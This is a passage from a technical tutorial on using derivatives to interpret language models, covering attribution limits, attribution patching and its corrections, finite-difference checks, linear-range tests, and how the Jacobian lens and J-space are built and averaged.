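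The user wants to tell two possible behaviours apart within a distance $\delta$ of the input, as one feature varies. Perhaps in one the output rises and in the other it falls. Two further conditions have to hold:

- The feature can take values in an interval that extends beyond the range of interest on both sides, and the baseline has some probability of falling in the part of that interval outside the range.
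- The class of possible models is rich enough. It has to include every function that shows the chosen behaviour within the range, whatever the other features are, and continues outside it in two linear pieces. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition for piecewise linear behaviours.

Under these conditions, a rule may choose between the two behaviours using only the attribution. Its specificity is the probability that it correctly accepts the first behaviour, and its sensitivity is the probability that it correctly detects the second, each for the worst-case model with that behaviour. By the theorem, the specificity of any such rule is at most 1 minus its sensitivity. Tossing a coin reaches this limit, with 0.5 for each.

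An example with one feature shows why. Suppose the input is 1, the baseline is 0, and the range of interest is 0.9 to 1.1. Model A outputs $x$ everywhere. Model B outputs $2 - x$ within the range, and to the left of it follows a straight line from 0 at the baseline to 1.1 at $x = 0.9$. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires both attributions to be 1, even though near the input model A's output rises with $x$ and model B's falls. With more features, the proof uses models that depend on only one of them, and linearity reduces the problem to this case. Adjusting the model outside the range can produce any score for any behaviour inside it.

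This is a worst-case result, and training might never produce a model like B. Bilodeau and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that the problem extends beyond contrived models. For a simple family of polynomials with a random coefficient, they prove that the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope more than a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions could identify which way to move a feature and which features the output was sensitive to. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method did about as well as guessing.

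The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient because the gradient isn't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that the gradient can reliably separate sensitive from insensitive models when the perturbation is small enough, but how small depends on the model. For any fixed distance, the squared-factor construction gives two models with the same gradient at the input, one flat and the other not. The theorem doesn't apply to the Jacobian lens either, since its scores don't have to add up to a change from a baseline. But the lens still has the more basic problem that finitely many derivatives don't determine a function away from the points where they are measured.

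They propose defining the end-task concretely and testing it directly. "Is this feature important?" becomes "Does the output change by at least $\varepsilon$ when this feature moves by up to $\delta$?" The researcher then runs the model on many altered inputs and checks whether the output changes that much. If the model satisfies a known Lipschitz bound, the researcher can detect a change of that size with any desired reliability by doing enough runs, although the number needed grows exponentially with the number of features that move together. For the spider prompt, the corresponding question might be whether Claude still answers 8 after an experimenter removes the spider direction at a chosen layer. Running the model once with that edit answers the question for that prompt.

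## Taking the measurement and finding how far it holds

Running a network with an edited activation shows the effect of that one edit, while a derivative estimates the effects of all sufficiently small edits to the activation. Researchers therefore often compute derivatives first and save edited runs for the cases that matter. To compute a derivative, they have to choose which quantity to vary, which quantity to measure in response, and the units.

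### Source, target and units

The source is an activation at a particular layer and position, together with a direction to push it in. For the spider prompt, it might be the residual stream at the last position, halfway through the model, pushed along the "spider" direction. A push at an earlier position can affect the answer only through attention, so it has no effect after the last attention block.

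The simplest target is one logit, such as the score for "8". But adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so that score can rise without "8" becoming more likely. The difference between the logits of "8" and "6" avoids this problem, but it misses changes that mainly raise the logit of "10". The log-probability of "8" takes every token into account, but it becomes less sensitive to the logit of "8" as the probability of "8" approaches 1. Its derivative with respect to that logit is 1 minus the probability, or 0.01 when the probability is 0.99. The final residual stream keeps the most information, but it is a vector of several thousand numbers that someone still has to interpret.

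*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines the Jacobian lens with the final residual stream as its target, but the default lens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 targets the layer before it. Including the last block sometimes made the readouts noisier, perhaps because that block specialises in calibrating the next-token prediction. The paper's pseudocode sums the effects on the target at the current position and every later one, so in a 128-token text it sums 128 effects for the first token and one for the last.

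A derivative is a rate, so its size depends on the variable's units. Suppose $y = ab$, with $a = 10$ and $b = 0.1$, so the output is 1. The derivative is 0.1 with respect to $a$ and 10 with respect to $b$, so $b$ looks a hundred times as important. Multiplying each derivative by the variable's current value gives 1 for both. Raising either variable by 1% raises the output by 1%, and setting either to 0 makes the output 0.

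As with $10x + y$ in the previous section, the right comparison depends on how far the variables move in practice. If both vary by about 1, $b$ matters far more, but if each varies by about a tenth of its own value, they matter equally. Inside a network, the scale of an activation can be arbitrary. Multiplying a ReLU's incoming weights and bias by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 leaves every output the same, but it makes the derivative with respect to that unit's activation 100 times smaller. A sensible unit for the "spider" direction is therefore a change that occurs in practice, such as the distance between the activations for a prompt about spiders and one about ants.

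### Computing the derivative

A network is a chain of simple operations, each with a known derivative. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the whole network is the product of the Jacobians of its operations. Automatic differentiation multiplies a vector by these Jacobians one at a time, without writing out the matrices.

In forward mode, the software carries a push at the source through each step, which gives the response of every output to that push. In backward mode, it starts with one output and works back, which gives that output's sensitivity to every activation at every layer and position. Backward mode needs more memory because it must store the intermediate values from the ordinary run.

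| What the researcher wants | Method | Passes per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of one small push on every output | Forward mode | 1 |
| Sensitivity of one score to every activation | Backward mode | 1 |
| Full Jacobian between two vectors of 4,096 entries | Either mode | 4,096 |
| Effect of one large push | Ordinary run with the edit | 1 |

The Jacobian lens needs the full matrix, so it takes one backward pass per output dimension. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, a thousand prompts would take about 4 million backward passes, although each pass computes results for all layers and the software can run many in a batch.

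Researchers also have to decide whether to let the push change where the model attends. Suppose an attention head gives a position a weight of 0.5, copies a value of 4 from it, and adds their product to a score. A push at that position raises the weight at a rate of 0.1 and the value at a rate of 1. The score then rises at a rate of $0.1 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.9$. If the researcher holds the attention pattern fixed, the score rises at a rate of only 0.5.

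Attention patterns are easy to hold fixed by blocking the gradient through the queries and keys, the vectors that a head compares to determine where to attend. The result then shows only what the push would do if every head kept attending where it does now. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compared the lens with and without fixed patterns and found that both versions recovered intermediate concepts about equally well, though fixing the patterns sometimes gave directions whose removal changed the model's output more.

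### Checking it against finite differences

Automatic differentiation is exact, up to rounding, for the calculation the software differentiated. If a programmer picks the wrong position or accidentally blocks part of the gradient, the software still returns a plausible number. A programmer can check that number by changing the activation by a small amount $h$, running the model again, and comparing the number with the change in the output divided by $h$.

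The choice of $h$ matters. In the two-input example from the introduction, moving a distance $h$ makes the first output $6 + 3.6h + 0.48h^2$, so the true slope at the start is 3.6. Suppose that the computer stores outputs to only three decimal places:

| Step $h$ | Stored output | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.080 | 4.08 |
| 0.1 | 6.365 | 3.65 |
| 0.01 | 6.036 | 3.6 |
| 0.001 | 6.004 | 4 |
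| 0.0001 | 6.000 | 0 |

Large steps give the wrong slope because the function curves, and very small steps give the wrong slope because rounding removes the change. Real models have the same problem. Many run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so a logit near 20 can't change by 0.01. In the 32-bit format, neighbouring values in that range are about two millionths apart.

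Stepping in both directions and dividing the difference between the two outputs by $2h$ reduces the error from curvature, and in this example removes it. The researcher then looks for a range of step sizes over which the estimate stays constant, and compares that value with the derivative. If they disagree, the cause is probably a bug or a kink where the slopes on the two sides differ. If the researcher held attention patterns fixed when computing the derivative, they have to hold them fixed in the altered runs too.

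### Attribution patching

Attribution patching uses a derivative to predict the effect of a large change. It approximates activation patching, in which researchers run a model on two contrasting prompts, then rerun one of them with a single component's activation copied from the other. One prompt might name Barcelona and Spain, and the other Beijing and China. The resulting change in the target is the component's effect. Each component needs its own run, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in the language model Chinchilla 70B.

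If $a$ is the original activation, $a'$ the replacement and $M$ the target, attribution patching estimates the effect as

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot (a' - a).$$

Attribution patching multiplies each component's derivative by the change that patching would make to that component, so all the estimates are in the same units. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every component at once. A researcher can then actually patch the components with the largest estimates. This reveals which effects were overestimated, but it does not find important components whose estimates were too small to be selected.

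In Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, Kramár and colleagues found two common ways that derivatives miss components whose patching has a large effect. One occurs when attention is saturated, meaning nearly all of a head's weight is on one position. Suppose a head attends to two positions, and the score of one exceeds the other's by 8. The higher-scoring position's weight is then about 0.9997, and the derivative of that weight with respect to the score difference is about 0.0003. If a patch lowers the difference by 10, the derivative predicts that the weight will drop by about 0.003, but it actually drops by 0.88.

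A linear estimate can also be far off when effects cancel. Suppose a component raises a score by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.95 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.05. If the estimate overstates only the indirect effect, by 5%, the estimated total is 0.0025, a twentieth of the true value.

Their revised method, AtP\*, addresses each problem separately. For queries and keys, it recalculates the attention weights exactly and applies the linear approximation only to what comes after them. This takes less computation than two extra forward passes. To deal with cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. If effects along two routes cancel, blocking one route reveals the effect along the other. Of three neurons whose effects were recovered this way, two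 had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as expected if direct and indirect effects cancel. The third had no direct effect, so something else must have hidden it, perhaps cancellation between indirect routes.

The repairs don't guarantee that nothing is missing, so Kramár and colleagues also patch random subsets of the remaining components. If the components' effects roughly add up, this puts a statistical upper limit on the largest effect still undetected. They tested how well the method ranks components, not whether its estimated effects are the right size. A good ranking is enough for choosing what to patch, but it doesn't show how far the linear approximation holds.

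### Successors to AtP\*

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, later measured the size of the errors by comparing estimates with real patches in models of up to 9 billion parameters. Most of the error came from the rest of the network's response to the patch, not from the curvature of the patched component. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole path to the output was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with local curvature alone gave errors above 750%.

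Their own correction uses the second derivative of the target along the change $\delta = a' - a$, which software can get by differentiating the gradient once more. The corrected estimate is $\hat\Delta + \tfrac12\delta^{\mathsf T}H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Comparing the two terms also gives a reliability score,

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\mathsf T}H\delta|}{2|\hat\Delta|}.$$

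In the two-input example, the score is $0.48/3.6 = 0.13$ for a step of 1 and $12/18 = 0.67$ for a step of 5. These are exactly the relative errors, because that function has no higher-order terms. A real network has them, so the score is only a guide to the error. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components were that far off.

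The correction can also make the estimates worse. The errors below are averages over the five components with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects. In the name task, a model completes a sentence such as "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", and the contrasting prompt has the names swapped.

| Model and task | Derivative alone | One correction | Five smaller corrections |
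|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 |

On Pythia-410M, the patch was so large that adding the second-order term doubled the error. Splitting the patch into five parts and recomputing the gradient and curvature for each brought the error below that of the first-order estimate. On the factual task, where the contrasting prompt had one original token replaced by a random one, the error was still almost half the range with five parts.

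A more recent method corrects the errors without calculating curvature. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) reports that many components' errors have the same sign within a prompt, and that a component's errors tend to recur across prompts for the same task. The method therefore actually patches a representative sample of components and adds the sample's median error to the estimates for the rest. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch the components with the largest estimates.

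Errors that recur across prompts matter more for anyone who plans to average, because averaging shrinks only the errors whose sign varies from prompt to prompt. Zhang and colleagues corrected each component's average effect using its errors on earlier prompts, which reduced the error in these averages by 75% to 79% on a factual task.

### The detached Jacobian

The detached Jacobian of *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, which the introduction contrasted with true sensitivity, consists of one matrix $J_i^+$ for each input token. Multiplying the matrices by the token embeddings $x_i$ and adding up the results reproduces the model's final vector:

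$$y = \sum_i J_i^+ x_i.$$

The software treats the attention weights, the normalisation factors and part of each activation function as constants. In 32-bit arithmetic, the reconstruction error is about a millionth of the output's spread. The ordinary Jacobian doesn't reproduce the output this way.

The Swish activation function, which many language models use, illustrates the method. Swish multiplies $x$ by a gate between 0 and 1 that itself depends on $x$. At $x = 2$ the gate is 0.881 and the output is 1.762. Freezing the gate gives a detached slope of 0.881, and $0.881 \times 2$ is exactly the output. The true derivative is 1.091, because increasing $x$ also increases the gate. If $x$ rises to 2.1, the output rises by 0.1093. Using the true derivative gives a predicted rise of 0.1091, while using the detached slope gives 0.0881. The detached slope therefore reproduces the output at $x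 = 2$ but gives a poor estimate of how the output changes nearby.

Exactness at one input also barely constrains the function. For any nonzero input $x$ and any output $y$, the matrix $yx^{\mathsf T}/(x^{\mathsf T}x)$ maps $x$ exactly to $y$. If the matrix can differ for every input, any function that sends 0 to 0 can be described exactly this way, however nonlinear it is. A global linear description would need one matrix that works for many inputs, but the detached matrices have to be recomputed for each input.

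The detached Jacobian comes from the gates and attention weights that the model used on that input, unlike an arbitrary matrix that fits the output. It divides the output exactly among the input tokens, and researchers can apply it to a single layer or block without training anything. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". A few directions account for most of the detached matrices' effect, and these decode to vocabulary tokens including "most" and "one". In other models, similar directions decode to words about bridges and local geography, including the Golden Gate Bridge. The method is useful for describing how a model produced one answer, but predicting how the answer would change requires the ordinary derivative or rerunning the model with an edit.

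### How far one linear map reaches

For some kinds of knowledge, a derivative stays accurate far from the point where it was taken. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Sen Sharma et al., 2023) covers 47 relations, such as the instrument a musician plays. The researchers computed the Jacobian of the model's final hidden state with respect to its representation of a subject, such as Miles Davis. They averaged the Jacobians over eight examples and tested whether the resulting linear map gave the same first token as the full model for other subjects. This is a demanding test because moving from one musician to another is far from an infinitesimal change.

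For 48% of the relations, the map recovered the model's answer for a majority of subjects. Researchers could also run many of the maps in reverse to find an edit that changed the answer, such as from "trumpet" to "guitar". But for some relations, linear methods failed almost completely. GPT-J, the main model in the study, correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, yet no linear method matched its answer more than 6% of the time. The map's accuracy also depended on the layer. For the sport that an athlete plays, the map worked from about layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J and then abruptly failed.

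Even where the maps worked, the Jacobian underestimated the size of the change. Hernandez and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying the Jacobian by a constant (2.25 for GPT-J), which they fitted to the model's behaviour and could not have derived from the Jacobian alone. They link the underestimate to layer normalisation, which rescales activations and so prevents changes in their length from passing through in the usual way. The test checked only whether the top token matched, so a map could pass while getting the size of the change wrong. The results are therefore good evidence that derivatives can find the right direction over a long distance, but they also give reason not to trust the derivatives' magnitude.

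### Plateaus and boundaries

Real activations may sit on plateaus, which is one reason a derivative can understate the effect of a large change. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found regions where small changes to an activation hardly affect the output, separated by boundaries where the output is highly sensitive. The regions become more distinct with training and in larger models, and similar prompts tend to fall in the same region. They appear to be much larger than the polytopes that earlier researchers studied, which are the small cells within which a ReLU network is exactly linear.

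An experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* traces such a boundary through the layers. Gurnee and colleagues took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the blank with a mixture of two countries' input embeddings,

$$(1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A,$$

moving $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. At each layer, they measured how far the activation had moved along the straight line from its value for pure B to its value for pure A. This share is 0 at one end and 1 at the other by construction, so what matters is how it gets from one to the other.

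In early layers, the share rose smoothly, roughly in proportion to $\alpha$. From about layer 38 (where 100 is the full depth of the model), it stayed near 0 or near 1 and switched sharply at a threshold. The threshold differed between trials, so the researchers aligned the trials at their thresholds before combining them. Otherwise, the sharp switches would have blurred into a gentle slope. The measurement doesn't use the Jacobian lens, so the switch isn't an artefact of the lens. But mixtures of two countries' embeddings don't occur in ordinary text, and the measurement doesn't capture any movement away from the straight line.

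A simple curve with the same shape shows what a derivative reveals at each point:

$$y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-20(x - 0.5)}}.$$

It is nearly flat at 0, climbs steeply around $x = 0.5$, and is nearly flat again at 1.

| Starting point | Slope | Move to | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, on the plateau | 0.049 | 0.8 | 0.030 | 0.995 |
| 0.5, at the boundary | 5 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.498 |

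The plateau is a case of saturation, and the derivative there doesn't reveal the boundary ahead. Extrapolating from it understates the change by a factor of more than 30. At the boundary, the derivative shows that the output is about to switch and which way to push, but extrapolating from it overstates the change threefold because the curve soon levels off. If ordinary prompts mostly put activations on plateaus, small derivatives will be common even for concepts that matter a lot. Plateaus might also explain part of the underestimate in GPT-J, but Hernandez and colleagues didn't test this.

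The result from the mixture experiment may not apply to a derivative that starts at a later layer. The switch was about equally sharp at every layer from 38 onward, so most of the sharpening seems to happen before then. By layer 60, nearly every activation was already close to that of one country or the other. A researcher would have to mix activations directly at layer 60 to learn how the rest of the model responds to states in between.

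### A step-size test and a stopping rule

The following test measures the linear range for one prompt and one direction. It requires only editing activations and rerunning the model.

1. Fix the layer, position, direction and target, and decide whether attention patterns may change. Set a tolerance, such as 20% of the predicted change, and the largest step that the claim covers.
2. Compute the slope $g$ along the direction by automatic differentiation, in 32-bit arithmetic.
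3. Push the activation by a thousandth of its own length and double the push until it reaches the activation's full length. At each step, run the model once with the push added and once with it subtracted.
4. Use the smallest steps to check the slope. The two-sided estimate should stay within about 2% of $g$ over three consecutive doublings. If it doesn't, try smaller steps, then look for rounding, a kink or a bug before going on.
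5. From there upward, compare the actual change with $gh$ for the added push and $-gh$ for the subtracted one. Stop at the first step where either error exceeds the tolerance. The linear range is the last step that passed.
6. Whatever the result, run the largest step that the claim covers.

There are 11 step sizes between a thousandth of the activation's length and its full length, so the test takes at most 22 edited runs. It also needs the original run, one backward pass and perhaps a final edited run for step 6.

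The rule is to stop at the first failure because a curve can meet the derivative's prediction again by accident. On the curve above, the slope at the plateau predicts that a step of 20 will raise the output by 0.987, and the actual increase is 0.998. The error is only about 1%, although the prediction was badly wrong for a step of 0.6. Someone who tested only the larger step would conclude that the derivative holds for steps as large as 20.

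Step 6 matters most when the slope is close to 0. A percentage error means little there, so the researcher should set an absolute tolerance, such as 0.1 logits, before starting. If the largest step also has almost no effect, whether added or subtracted, the target probably doesn't depend much on this direction alone for this prompt. If it has a large effect, the activation was on a plateau.

The previous section's testable claim about the spider prompt specified pushes of up to a tenth of the activation's length, a 20% tolerance and at least 95% of prompts. To check it on 200 prompts, a researcher would run the test on each and count how many have a linear range of at least a tenth. The claim holds for this sample if at least 190 do. If the push size starts at 0.001 and doubles each time, it jumps from 0.064 to 0.128, so the researcher should add a step at exactly 0.1.

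## Averaging over many inputs

Suppose a network computes $y = sx$, where $s$ is +1 in half of all contexts and −1 in the other half. The derivative of $y$ with respect to $x$ is $s$, so its average over contexts is 0, even though raising $x$ by 1 always makes the output rise or fall by 1. The average of the squared derivative is 1, which shows that $x$ affects the output but not in which direction.

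Text can easily produce such cases. Ostrow and colleagues give the example of a prompt stating that today is opposite day, so the model has to reprocess everything else with that rule in mind. A slope that is positive in ordinary prompts might then be negative.

### Mean, median, mean square and the full distribution

A researcher who has measured one slope in many contexts has to summarise the results somehow, and each summary hides something different.

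| Slopes in 100 contexts | Mean | Median | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50, −1 in 50 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 in all 100 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0 in 90, 2 in 10 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0 in 99, 20 in one | 0.2 | 0 | 4 |

The last three rows have the same mean, but it describes a typical context only in the second row. In the third, the variable matters a lot in a tenth of contexts and not at all in the rest. In the fourth, the entire mean comes from one context. A researcher who sampled 10 of those 100 contexts at random would miss that context nine times in ten and get a mean of 0. If the sample included it, the mean would be 2.

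The median is robust to outliers, but it also misses anything that matters in fewer than half of the contexts. When the measurement is a matrix, the medians for single variables also don't give the median for a combination of them. Suppose the slopes with respect to two variables are (1, 0) in one context, (0, 1) in another and (0, 0) in a third. Each variable's median slope is 0, but the slope for raising both together is 1 in two of the three contexts, so its median is 1. The mean slope for a combination can be calculated from the means for single variables, because averaging is linear.

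Keeping the full distribution of slopes loses no information, and for one direction and one target it takes only one number per context. For a whole Jacobian with 4,096 rows and columns, a thousand contexts produce about 17 billion numbers per layer. A practical compromise is to keep the distribution for the few directions a claim is about and summarize the rest by the squared mean slope divided by the mean squared slope. This ratio is 1 when every context has the same slope and 0 when the slopes cancel. In the table, the ratios are 0, 1, 0.1 and 0.01.

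### The Jacobian norm and generalisation

An average that prevents cancellation has helped to support a global claim. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) studied thousands of fully connected image classifiers. They computed the Jacobian of each network's class probabilities with respect to the pixels, took its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and averaged the norm over test images. Squaring the entries keeps positive and negative derivatives from cancelling, so $y = sx$ would have an average of 1.

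Most of the experiments included only networks that classified every training image correctly, so that differences in performance on new images reflected generalisation. Networks with a smaller average norm tended to generalise better. Training on random labels raised the norm, while adding shifted copies of the training images lowered it. The norm also helped predict how a network would do on individual test images.

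Novak and colleagues measured sensitivity along an ellipse in pixel space that passed through three training images. The network was much less sensitive near the images than between them, so the choice of inputs affected the average. Averaging over random pixels would have measured sensitivity at inputs that the network never receives in use.

Derivatives work well here partly because the claim compares networks, so the average doesn't need to preserve the direction of any derivative, and partly because test accuracy gives an independent measure of the global property. The evidence is still a correlation, and Novak and colleagues caution against extending it to tasks such as weather forecasting, where there may be no reason to favour insensitive functions. They also report that the Jacobian of the probabilities predicted test performance better than the Jacobian of the logits. The slope of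 a probability $p$ with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$, which falls from 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ to about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$, so some of the correlation might reflect how confident the networks are.

### Building the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens needs directions, so it uses the mean and accepts cancellation. Gurnee and colleagues argue that some cancellation is desirable. A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general disposition to say a word with the particular use that the prompt makes of the concept, and averaging is meant to keep only the general part. For layer $\ell$, they define

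$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial z_{t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $z_{t'}$ is the final residual stream at the same position or a later one. The average runs over prompts and over both positions. Their pseudocode computes this matrix in four steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt and store the residual stream at every layer and position.
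2. Choose one entry of the final vector, add up its values over all positions in the text, and backpropagate the total. For each source position, this gives the summed effect on that entry at the current and later positions.
3. Average the result over source positions to get one row of the prompt's matrix, and repeat for every other entry.
4. Average the matrices over all prompts.

To read an activation $h$, the lens skips the remaining layers, multiplies $h$ by $J_\ell$, and applies the model's usual last steps:

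$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h)\big).$$

A toy model with two-dimensional activations and two vocabulary words shows what the averaging does. Let the final vector's first entry be the score of "ant" and its second the score of "spider", and suppose that the Jacobians in two contexts are

$$J_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

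For the activation $(1, 3)$, the average $J$ gives "ant" a score of 1 and "spider" a score of 6. The first context's Jacobian gives 7 and 3, which reverses the ranking. The second activation entry strongly affects "ant" in both contexts, but with opposite signs, so the effects cancel in the average and the lens shows no effect.

Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a J-lens vector, the direction at layer $\ell$ that the lens associates with one token. Apart from the rescaling, a token's score is the inner product of its J-lens vector with the activation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) points out that, because averaging is linear, a J-lens vector is also the direction in which a small change of fixed length to the activation raises the token's score most on average. It may still be a poor direction in any particular context.

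### Averaging or summing over later positions

The formula averages over target positions, while the pseudocode sums over them. The effect of this difference depends on how one interprets the average. A text of 128 tokens has 8,256 pairs of a source position and a target position. If the average gives every pair equal weight, the pseudocode's matrix is 64.5 times as large and otherwise identical. The final rescaling removes this factor, so the word rankings and the swaps stay the same. The factor would cause errors only if someone used the matrix to predict the size of an effect.

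But one could also read the formula as averaging over the targets for each source position, then over the sources. The last token's only target is itself, so that pair would get 128 times the weight of each of the first token's 128 pairs. The pseudocode weights all pairs equally, so early tokens contribute more to the total because they have more targets. If the Jacobians at early and late positions differ, the two procedures give different directions and possibly different rankings.

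*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) reports that the reference code also sums over later positions, averages over source positions, and skips the first 16 positions of each prompt because attention to them is unusual. Anyone comparing two versions of the lens should check these conventions first.

### From J-lens vectors to the J-space

A vocabulary has far more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so the J-lens vectors can usually combine to form any activation, in many different ways. The set of all their combinations is therefore useless as a description of what the model is ready to output. Gurnee and colleagues instead define the J-space as the set of activations that are sums of at most $k$ J-lens vectors with nonnegative coefficients, where $k$ is usually no more than 25.

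For each choice of $k$ vectors, the allowed sums form a cone, and the J-space is the union of all these cones. It isn't a subspace, because adding two activations that each need 25 vectors can give one that needs 50. An activation's J-space component is the point in the J-space nearest to it. The researchers approximate this point with gradient pursuit, which adds one vector at a time and refits the coefficients.

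A sparse decomposition can differ from a list of the highest scores. Suppose the J-lens vectors are $(1, 0)$ for "spider", $(0.96, 0.28)$ for "spiders" and $(0, 1)$ for "legs", and the activation is $(3, 1)$. The scores are 3, 3.16 and 1, so the top two words are near-duplicates. Pursuit picks "spiders" first, then "legs", because the remainder points mostly towards "legs". It ends with 3.125 of "spiders" and 0.125 of "legs". This is less redundant, but 3 of "spider" and 1 of "legs" also reproduce the activation exactly, so the list of concepts depends partly on the algorithm.

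The limit of 25 comes from a comparison with chance. In *J-Space*, the researchers kept adding J-lens vectors until the next one improved the reconstruction by less than a control with random directions did. In the middle layers, the median stopping point levelled off at around 25. The J-space component accounted for at most 10% of the variance in activations.

### Settings, variants and heavy tails

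The default lens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 averages over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens. Gurnee and colleagues also fitted lenses on smaller samples and found that just 10 prompts were enough to beat the older lenses, with modest gains after that. If the slope for some direction were randomly +1 or −1 in each context, an average over 10 independent contexts would typically differ from the true mean of zero by about 0.3, and one over 1,000 by about 0.03. Ten prompts supply more than a thousand positions, though positions in the same text aren't independent. The result suggests that the part of the Jacobian common to all texts is large enough to detect despite the noise.

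Other variants counted only effects on the current position or only effects on later ones. Some also left out each text's opening tokens and positions just before punctuation. None of these changes much affected how well the lens recovered concepts.

They found that the individual Jacobians were sometimes heavy-tailed, with a few samples far larger than the rest, as in the last row of the table of slopes. They tried replacing the mean with the median, leaving out positions with unusually large activations, and leaving out prompts with unusually large Jacobians. The mean still recovered concepts slightly better than the median did, so the large samples probably carry useful information as well as noise.

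Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, looked at where the large samples come from. In Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, a small share of position pairs accounted for most of the Jacobian's squared size. Many of these pairs linked a position to itself or a near neighbour. Others involved positions that influenced many later ones or were influenced by many earlier ones.

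They then built lenses from selected pairs only, and counted the combinations of layer and position at which a known intermediate concept ranked in the top ten. These are averages over six tasks:

| Pairs used | Combinations showing the concept |
|---|---|
| All | 18.7 |
| Largest 20% | 22.1 |
| Largest 10% | 22.0 |
| Largest 1% | 16.5 |
| Same position only | 17.1 |
| All except same position | 15.0 |

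Discarding the smallest Jacobians helped, but keeping only the very largest did not. Removing either kind of pair made the results worse, so the lens appears to combine what the model will output immediately with what it may output later. Yan and colleagues describe the work as in progress.

### Which directions survive

Ostrow and colleagues express the lens's preference as a product of three factors. The lens's average response to a push in a given direction equals

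- the average size of the effect, ignoring its direction,
- times a number between 0 and 1 for how consistent the effect is across later positions,
- times a number between 0 and 1 for how consistent it is across contexts.

For $y = sx$, the size is 1 and the consistency across contexts is 0. If $s$ were +1 in 75% of contexts, the consistency would be 0.5. A concept can therefore rank low in the lens either because it has little effect or because its effects cancel across contexts, and the lens alone can't be used to tell which.

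One test of the theory used an artificial task that works much like $y = sx$. A hidden state appeared in the text, but an extra signal sometimes flipped how it appeared. The consistency should have been 0 for states flipped at random, 0.75 for states usually shown correctly, and 1 for states always shown correctly. In small two-layer transformers, the values measured with the lens were in the right order, but the value for randomly flipped states was well above 0.

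One possible reason is that the network had already undone the flip. If an early layer computes $u = sx$ and later layers copy $u$ to the output, the slope with respect to $x$ averages 0, but the slope with respect to $u$ is 1 in every context. Whether the slopes cancel would then depend on which layer one measures.

Effects can also cancel across positions. If a push raises a score at the next token, lowers it at the one after, and keeps alternating, the plain average is close to 0. Ostrow and colleagues propose a family of lenses that multiply the effects by an oscillating weight before averaging, which would recover the alternating effect. In their artificial task, changing the weight's frequency changed which states the lens ranked highest, as the theory predicted. They suggest that such lenses might detect fast-changing information in language models, such as syntax, but they tested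 only toy models.

### Multiplying the whole activation

The step from the average Jacobian to a readout is harder to justify. Near an activation $h_0$, a first-order expansion says

$$f(h_0 + \delta) \approx f(h_0) + J(h_0)\,\delta.$$

A first-order Taylor expansion has a constant term, $f(h_0)$, and multiplies the Jacobian by a small change $\delta$. The lens drops the constant and multiplies the Jacobian by the whole activation. In effect, it treats the activation as a small change from zero, although a residual stream of all zeros never occurs.

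This estimate can be very inaccurate for a function like $\tanh$, which rises steeply around 0 and flattens out towards 1. At 3, its value is 0.995 and its slope is 0.00987, so slope times input is 0.030, which is too small by a factor of more than 30. Using the expansion properly doesn't help, since expanding around $h_0 = 3$ gives 0.965 at 0, where the true value is 0.

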